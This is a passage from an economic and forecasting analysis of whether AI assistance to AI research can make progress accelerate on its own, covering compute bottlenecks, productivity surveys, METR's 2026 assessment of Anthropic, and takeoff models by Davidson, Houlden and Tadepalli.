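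If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, σ no longer affects whether progress accelerates. Both inputs grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too, and progress again accelerates whenever r is above 1. The compute bottleneck would disappear even if thinking and experiments couldn't replace each other at all.

This argument depends on whether old tests stay useful. If a test has to use a fixed fraction of the computing power in the largest training run, greater efficiency improves the models that both produce but doesn't let the same chips run more tests. A laboratory might keep learning from GPT-2-sized models for some time, especially about ways to make training faster, but it would have more trouble using them to study abilities that only much larger models have.

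### Ideas that pay off only at scale

If the estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are right, small tests would have missed most of the past decade's progress. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors tested several well-known changes to language models on a small scale. Most less than doubled efficiency. Together, the changes, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped.

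Gundlach and his co-authors found less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. To explain the difference, Gundlach's team measured how the gains grew with computing power and extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023. This gave an estimated gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from two changes whose benefits increase with scale.

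The larger of these was the transformer. The other was a correction to how developers divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing data more slowly than model size. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice hardly matters in small training runs but wastes a lot of computing power in large ones. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments, which misled the field about large models.

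With gains like these, measured progress depends on the design used for comparison. If a developer trains the same modern design with more computing power each year, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything developed after 2023, including much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. Still, the results weaken the case for using historical efficiency gains to predict what a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could achieve.

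If future ideas are similar, a lack of computing power would cause two problems. Researchers would miss some good ideas in small tests, and their laboratory would gain little from the ones they recognized. Cunningham and colleagues isolate the second problem in their extreme case, C = min(A,T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, the feedback loop stops unless AI researchers find algorithms that suit a fixed stock of chips, even if they need no experiments. Because the limit on capability is T², ten times as much training compute would raise it 100-fold.

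### The tasks AI does worst

Labour also includes different kinds of work. AI may write code thousands of times faster than people but still need them to choose research directions or interpret confusing results. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many tasks, some done by machines and others by people. (He isn't the Charles Jones who devised the research equation.) In this model, σ measures how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another.

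Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every task they perform. If h is the share of the original research budget that went to the remaining tasks, and σ is below 1, research speeds up by at most:

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Jones sets people's share of the budget at two thirds, roughly the share in official statistics on research spending. At σ = 0.5, making all existing machines infinitely productive makes research only (3/2)², or 2.25, times as fast. Removing the machines' tasks as a constraint speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on more people adds another factor of 1.5.

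Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive AI takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do, research becomes four times as fast. If it takes over half, research becomes nine times as fast, and at 90%, 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it takes over 80%, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines.

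A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would do worse than Jones's formula predicts, because it couldn't spend its savings on more experiments. If experiments are half of its budget and σ is 0.5, research could at most quadruple under the formula, but only double with fixed chips. Revenue from AI could pay for more chips and raise the lower limit, though much more slowly than software can improve.

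Jones thinks a σ of about 0.5 is typical. An earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated roughly that value for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines. He also points out that computers do arithmetic enormously faster than economists can by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

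These examples may not apply to AI research. Jones expects far larger gains in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly like software design, since researchers write code and analyze results, but it also depends heavily on experiments. The share of human tasks that AI can do could also grow. If AI learns to do all of them, only the experiments and the time they take will still hold research back.

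### Waiting for training to finish

Even with excellent researchers and enough experiments, a laboratory has to wait while a new model trains. Greater efficiency can shorten the wait, as Eth and Davidson observe, but the laboratory has to divide each gain between a shorter training run and a more capable model.

Suppose the first run takes 90 days and efficiency rises tenfold between generations. If the laboratory uses the whole gain to improve the model, every run takes 90 days. If it splits the gain evenly between improving the model and shortening the run, effective compute still rises about 3.2-fold each generation, and run time falls by the same factor. The first four runs then take about 90, 28, 9 and 3 days. In theory, an infinite series of such runs would take about 132 days in total.

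In practice, some steps would take time no matter how fast training became. If testing and preparing each model takes 30 days, the four generations take 120, 58, 39 and 33 days, and every later generation takes at least 30. The laboratory could still complete seven generations in the first year, each with 3.2 times the effective compute of the one before.

These delays don't affect every improvement equally. While a new model trains, the existing AI researchers can keep working, and a change that lets the laboratory run more copies of them can take effect the same day. But the laboratory has to wait until the training run ends to get smarter AI researchers.

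## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI already writes much of the code at some laboratories, though it hasn't taken over any laboratory's research yet. Estimates of its effect on speed range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. They were made between early 2025 and October 2026, a period in which AI improved a lot. They also measure different things: how fast a person finishes a task, how much useful research that person gets done, and how fast the whole laboratory improves its models.

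### From faster tasks to a faster laboratory

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and AI lets her write it five times as fast. The same work now takes 60% + 8% = 68% of a week, so she can do about 1.5 times as much. If she fills the spare time with tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as tidying charts, the value of her work rises by less than the amount of work she does.

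The laboratory's gain is smaller still, because its progress also depends on computing power. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and σ is 1, a 1.5-fold rise in staff output multiplies research effort by 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.14. At λ = 0.6, this raises the rate of discovery by only 8%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a similar conversion in April 2026. It estimated that if AI really made all of a laboratory's staff work four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to 4^0.4. If the same exponent holds at other levels, staff working 1.6 times as fast would make progress 1.2 times as fast, and staff working 12 times as fast would make it 2.7 times as fast.

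The speedup from AI usually shrinks at each step from a single task to a whole laboratory, but it doesn't have to. An AI that also improved the choice of experiments could help the laboratory by more than the hours it saved staff.

### Trials and surveys

METR ran the best-known trial in the spring of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use it for that task. Relative to the estimates, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

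The trial covered a narrow case, since participants knew their projects very well and used early-2025 tools, and it measured only time per task. The gap between how much participants believed AI helped and what the trial measured is still more relevant than the slowdown itself, because most later figures are people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but had problems, which it described in a February update (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so the hours they recorded for each task were no longer reliable.

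Refusals can badly distort a trial. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and does nothing for the rest. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the trial will show no effect. METR's February 2026 progress report concludes that recent models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

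In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked about value in the same wording for three dates, respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. The answers were mostly consistent with each other, but they could still be too optimistic. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

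### What the laboratories report

Staff at AI companies report larger gains. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* For its successor, Mythos, the average estimate was a fourfold increase. Todd doubts the absolute size of these gains because the survey was informal and over-represented the heaviest users. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) asked the company for larger samples, better framing and finer-grained answer options.

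By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

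The amount of code engineers ship can be measured without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in the years before AI agents became common. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, modeled what this might imply for research. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried gave an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him.

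For example, if code and all other work each have a weight of one half in research output and σ is 1, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as concise and good as the old. If half of it is padding, or does things nobody would have bothered to program by hand, useful code increases only fourfold and the uplift falls to 2.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't divert scarce chips to these models unless it found them valuable. But the share may have started close to zero, and it measures how much AI the researchers use rather than how much they benefit from it.

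### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

None of these figures shows by itself whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that connects them, which in the notation used here is:

r × (response of R to C) × (response of C to A) > 1

C is the capability of the AI systems, each response is an elasticity, and the product is the strength of the loop.

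Cunningham and colleagues define C so that each ECI point raises its natural logarithm by 1. The second factor, x, is then roughly the percentage rise in research effort from one more ECI point. They estimate the third factor at about 6.5 by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them, on the assumption that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in training compute. For r they use 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The condition becomes:

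1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each ECI point must therefore increase research effort by about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, which must together at least double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

For the actual value of x they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so:

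x = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The uplift would have needed to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold over 16 points.

The 9% is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high and because they count the uplift of staff as if it were a rise in all research effort, including experiments. The pairing is also inexact, since the engineers were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably add more than the first ones did.

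The twelvefold uplift in the October poll meets the condition at r = 1 only if models have gained no more than about 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already gained that many, and Anthropic's newest internal models are presumably better. But if the reported uplift doubled after Mythos 5, the period since then would meet the condition as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. That doubling is very uncertain, given how the staff answered the question and how little we can learn from their answers about the laboratory's experiments.

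### How the verdict depends on r

The value r = 1 is uncertain because it is based on the threefold yearly gain in pre-training alone. If effort triples each year, Anson Ho's best guess for all of training would put r at about 2.1, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.6. The table shows the loop's strength for these values, using both the fourfold uplift and Greenblatt's 1.6-fold estimate over the same 16 points.

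| r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength with a fourfold uplift | Loop strength with a 1.6-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| 3.6 | 4% | 2.03 | 0.69 |

With a fourfold uplift, AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration if r were about 1.8 or higher, which is well inside the plausible range. With a 1.6-fold uplift, r would have to exceed 5. The conclusion that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends mainly on distrusting what the engineers reported. That distrust seems justified, but it supports the conclusion less strongly than the single figure of 9% suggests.

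Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate x that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. It assumes that the effective number of AI researchers is K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute that runs them and γ measures how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, x equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

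If AI researchers take up 10% of the research budget, x is only 1.5% to 3%, and at r = 1 the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the threshold at γ = 0.3, they would have to take up more than half of the budget. At γ = 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. The true share isn't public, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it is rising quickly, at least there. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it divides results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

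### Naam's case for a weak loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. The condition gives about the same strength at r = 1 with either a 1.6-fold uplift or a tenth of the budget going to AI researchers.

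Naam expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, and eventually to improve itself without human help. But he doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he sees diminishing returns at every stage before that.

Much of Naam's argument concerns the gap between benchmarks and real research. OpenAI published records of how often its models finished internal research tasks, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks of under 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's figure was similar. METR's tests of coding tasks had put the same measure at three hours for Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolated from ECI scores to estimate about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times the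 figure from OpenAI's own work.

He found the same pattern at Anthropic. The company's chart of its research showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously. To build its own successor, an AI would have to complete a long sequence of tasks that take people weeks or months, and a model that fails one short task in seven would fail early in that sequence.

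This is good evidence against full automation in the near term, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, which depends on how much AI raises research effort. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its users most of their time. The flat trend at OpenAI is also ambiguous, because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, even if those tasks would take a person no longer. Naam warns that the two sets of tasks differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

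### METR's study of Anthropic

Two months later METR published the first outside measurement of a whole laboratory's pace. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on efficiency, computing power, headcount and AI agent use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

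METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

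Unreleased models matter a lot here. Adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 it had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have accelerated by a larger factor than overall progress. Suppose training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold. At 1.9 times that pace, effective compute would grow 13.5^1.9, or about 140-fold, a year. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold. Anthropic's actual growth rates are secret, but such a large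 jump is one reason to wonder whether AECI exaggerates the general improvement.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes the laboratory about 1.6 times as fast. Using the exponent implied by Redwood's estimate, that corresponds to a true staff uplift of a little over threefold, which is twice Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos but far below the twelvefold in the polls.

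Staff told METR that most of this gain still came from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR didn't see evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. The finding is weak because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so the finding can't show whether more thinking can replace more experiments.

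### Doubts about the doubling

According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the estimate from all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Several other factors could make the doubling look larger than it is. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where training by trial and error works best. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But METR also lists reasons to think the estimate is too low. Some growth rates rose further in the most recent data, and AECI has at times understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

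Readers can't assess most of this evidence themselves. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data, although most of those working on the project accepted the doubling. They had previously thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on growing computing power.

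In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

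Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its internal ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between "just below 2" and "roughly 2" is well within the error of any of these methods, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

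### A faster trend in public data

Progress can speed up without help from AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four public measures of AI capability for acceleration, comparing a straight line through the data since 2023 with various curves and broken lines. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks.

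For those three measures, two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem step by step before answering. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

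Two straight lines with different slopes imply a one-time change of pace. Human researchers found a better method, and progress then continued at a higher but constant speed. If AI feedback had been driving the change, the slope would probably have kept rising with each generation.

Epoch AI's result also makes METR's comparison harder to interpret. The first reasoning models appeared partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline rate averages slower and faster progress. Some of the later doubling could come from the full effect of reasoning training rather than from AI assistance. METR had access to internal records that may rule this out, but readers of the public version can't check.

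### Why a doubling need not lead to runaway growth

A doubling in a laboratory's research speed could be temporary. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and research effort and efficiency both double every year. A new AI assistant then permanently multiplies research effort by four, on top of the annual doubling. Efficiency growth doubles immediately, because 4^0.5 is 2. But the easy discoveries also run out sooner, so growth falls to 1.33 times the old rate after two years and 1.14 times after four. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, with efficiency four times as high as it would have been, which puts the laboratory two years ahead of its old path.

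To keep growth at twice the old rate, research effort itself has to grow twice as fast. If staff and chips together used to triple it every year, it must now rise ninefold, so AI has to supply a further tripling year after year. That can happen through the feedback loop even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. At a strength of 0.5, an outside increase that would have raised effective compute by 1% makes the AI better, and the better AI adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, once growth has settled down, a loop of strength s multiplies the overall pace of progress by:

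1 / (1 − s)

This formula puts the earlier estimates on one scale. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam estimates, would speed up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25, and one with a strength of 0.56, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, by a factor of 2.3. METR's estimate that AI makes Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast corresponds to a strength of about 0.4. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Naam's range unless AI caused much less of the doubling than METR thinks or the boost is temporary. It is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

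The conversion is rough because Anthropic's growth has probably not settled. If its staff have only just adopted much better tools, part of the present speed is a temporary jump like the one in the example, and the loop is weaker than 0.4. If the loop has strengthened recently, growth has not yet risen to match, and the loop is stronger than 0.4.

At any feedback strength below 1, Anthropic's growth would gradually fade if it stopped hiring and buying chips. But the eventual pace rises steeply as the strength approaches 1, the threshold at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining. It is about 1.7 times the rate without feedback at a strength of 0.4, 5 times at 0.8, and 10 times at 0.9.

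## How forecasting models combine the assumptions

Takeoff speed depends on how the feedback loop changes as well as on its strength today, because AI will take over more of the research while the remaining discoveries get harder. Forecasting models simulate both changes. They differ mainly in their starting points, which inputs can grow, and how they treat experiments.

### The compute-centric framework

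Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) set the pattern for many later models. Ajeya Cotra and other forecasters had already used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. They then estimated when developers would have that much. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson kept this method but added the effect of AI on its own development.

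His framework divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Research effort depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the computing power that runs the AI, and the computing power for experiments. The research equation turns this effort into greater efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

A central input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition from 20% to all tasks takes four years. If automation raises that growth to an average of thirtyfold a year, the transition takes 2.7 years. If AI needs 100 million times as much, the transition takes 5.4 years even at the faster rate.

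With the settings Davidson chose, the framework predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. Updating the settings to reflect this, with no change to the theory, moves the prediction about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### Starting from full automation

In a 2025 model published by Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden considered only what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They then hold the number of chips constant, which they acknowledge is conservative.

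Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1. With w as labour's weight in research effort, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λw) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λw/β is above 1. They call this ratio r, but it is w × r in this report's notation because it already allows for limited experiments. They estimate that the ratio is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1. These figures allow for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

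The second main input is how much faster software would improve as soon as the extra labour arrived. Five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of all progress, software would improve about ten times as fast. Other methods gave software speed-ups of 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, close to the 7.7 (900^0.3) that their equation gives for λw = 0.3.

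The third input is a ceiling on efficiency, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the returns by the same amount, until they reach zero at the ceiling.

Suppose the returns start at 1.2, λw is 0.3 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings. The returns drop below 1 after six doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency was doubling every three months before automation, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. The first ten doublings take about three and a half months, the next ten take a little over five months, and the ten after that take more than 13 years.

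The example starts fast because it assumes that software doubles every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. Davidson and Houlden put recent growth in effective compute, which includes hardware, at only tenfold a year. Their broad definition of software may explain some of the difference. If software had instead supplied half of the tenfold growth, it would have doubled about every seven months, and every period in the example would be 2.4 times as long. The first ten doublings would still fit within a year, but the first twenty would take longer.

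Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40%.

The three-year and ten-year results depend on different inputs. Three years of progress is a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which a large initial speed-up can produce if returns don't fall too quickly. Ten years of progress also requires the ceiling on software to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and returns to stay favourable until software gets close to it.

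### Guesses inside a formal model

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. For instance, Davidson and Houlden had guessed that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning might add a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. Much of the evidence on the initial speed-up also came from asking five people to guess. The reader worried that the growth equations and simulations would make casual readers think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

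Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it considers each input from several angles. Writing out the model lets others see what the assumptions imply and try their own. He had also rounded the results to one significant figure and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. But he conceded that his estimate of the ceiling was especially speculative, and that one could reasonably use a much wider range and give more weight to very large explosions. He added more caveats and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be.

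The objection weakens the 20% figure much more than the 60% one. A thousandfold gain is well below even the lowest ceiling in the range, so raising the ceiling wouldn't change the 60% much. But about half of the ceilings in the range are too low to allow ten years of progress, so the 20% depends heavily on the height of the ceiling, which nobody knows how to measure.

### More tasks, and more work from each chip

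*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the current stage, in which AI can do some research tasks but not others. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because enough weak researchers could then replace any strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

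In Tadepalli's model, AI has to take over more tasks and also do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the labour of AI researchers measured in human equivalents, and h the share of tasks only humans can do. Two limits apply to research effort:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

The first is the total supply of labour. The second is the limit set by the tasks AI can't do, and has the same form as in Benjamin Jones's model.

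Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, even the equivalent of 100,000 AI researchers raises research effort only fourfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but the chips can run the equivalent of only 900 AI researchers, effort rises tenfold. If the chips can instead run the equivalent of 100,000, effort rises more than 90-fold.

We can now derive the condition for acceleration. Here A measures how much research each chip supplies when it runs AI, which can grow at a different rate from training efficiency. A 1% rise in A brings 1% more AI labour. If it also shrinks the human-only share by m%, the second limit rises by m/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates, so self-sustaining acceleration requires both:

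r > 1 and r × m/(1−σ) > 1

In this model, the same two conditions also send A to infinity in finite time.

Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Four published estimates, when pooled, suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Converted to logarithms, these rates give an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

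The second condition is harder to measure because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* attributes 46% of its growth to software. At σ = 0.61, the left side of the second condition is 3.45, far above the threshold.

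Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, the takeover of new tasks alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

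The estimate of efficiency growth strongly affects r. The most relevant of the four estimates measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. On its own, it would give an r of 1.36. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach et al., counts only gains that don't depend on scale and would give an r of about 0.1.

The model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments make up two thirds of research effort and the computing power for them has grown 3.7-fold a year, r falls from 1.07 to about 0.8. If the stock of chips were fixed, the condition for acceleration would be even stricter.

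The wide margin on the second condition may also be misleading. It depends on AI's horizon growing as fast on real research as on METR's tests, but OpenAI's records of its own research tasks showed almost no growth over the first seven months of 2026. If those records are representative, the share of research that only people can do has barely shrunk, and the second condition could fail too. On the other hand, the model would treat an AI with far better research taste than any human as only a more efficient worker. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what would happen afterwards.

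### When AI pays for more chips

Davidson and Houlden's model and Tadepalli's both hold the number of chips constant. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, describes a model in which the number of chips can grow. Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek set out the full version in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

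The model covers the whole economy, including research on AI software and computing hardware, and the production of goods and services. AI workers can do some of the tasks in each sector. When they raise output, part of the gain can be spent on chips to run more AI workers and train better models. AI workers also help design better chips and algorithms, so progress in each sector speeds up the others.

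Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. This depends on labour's share of the economy, the returns to research in each technology and the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive.

A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, σ is 1, and AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f% everywhere. If r is 1 for AI software and 5 for chips, software efficiency eventually rises by f% and chip performance by 5f%. Output rises by about 1.5f% if labour earns two thirds of income, r for the wider economy is 0.32, and investment in other machinery keeps pace. If spending on AI chips grows in line with output, the original 1% leads to a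 further rise in AI labour of:

f + 5f + 1.5f = 7.5f

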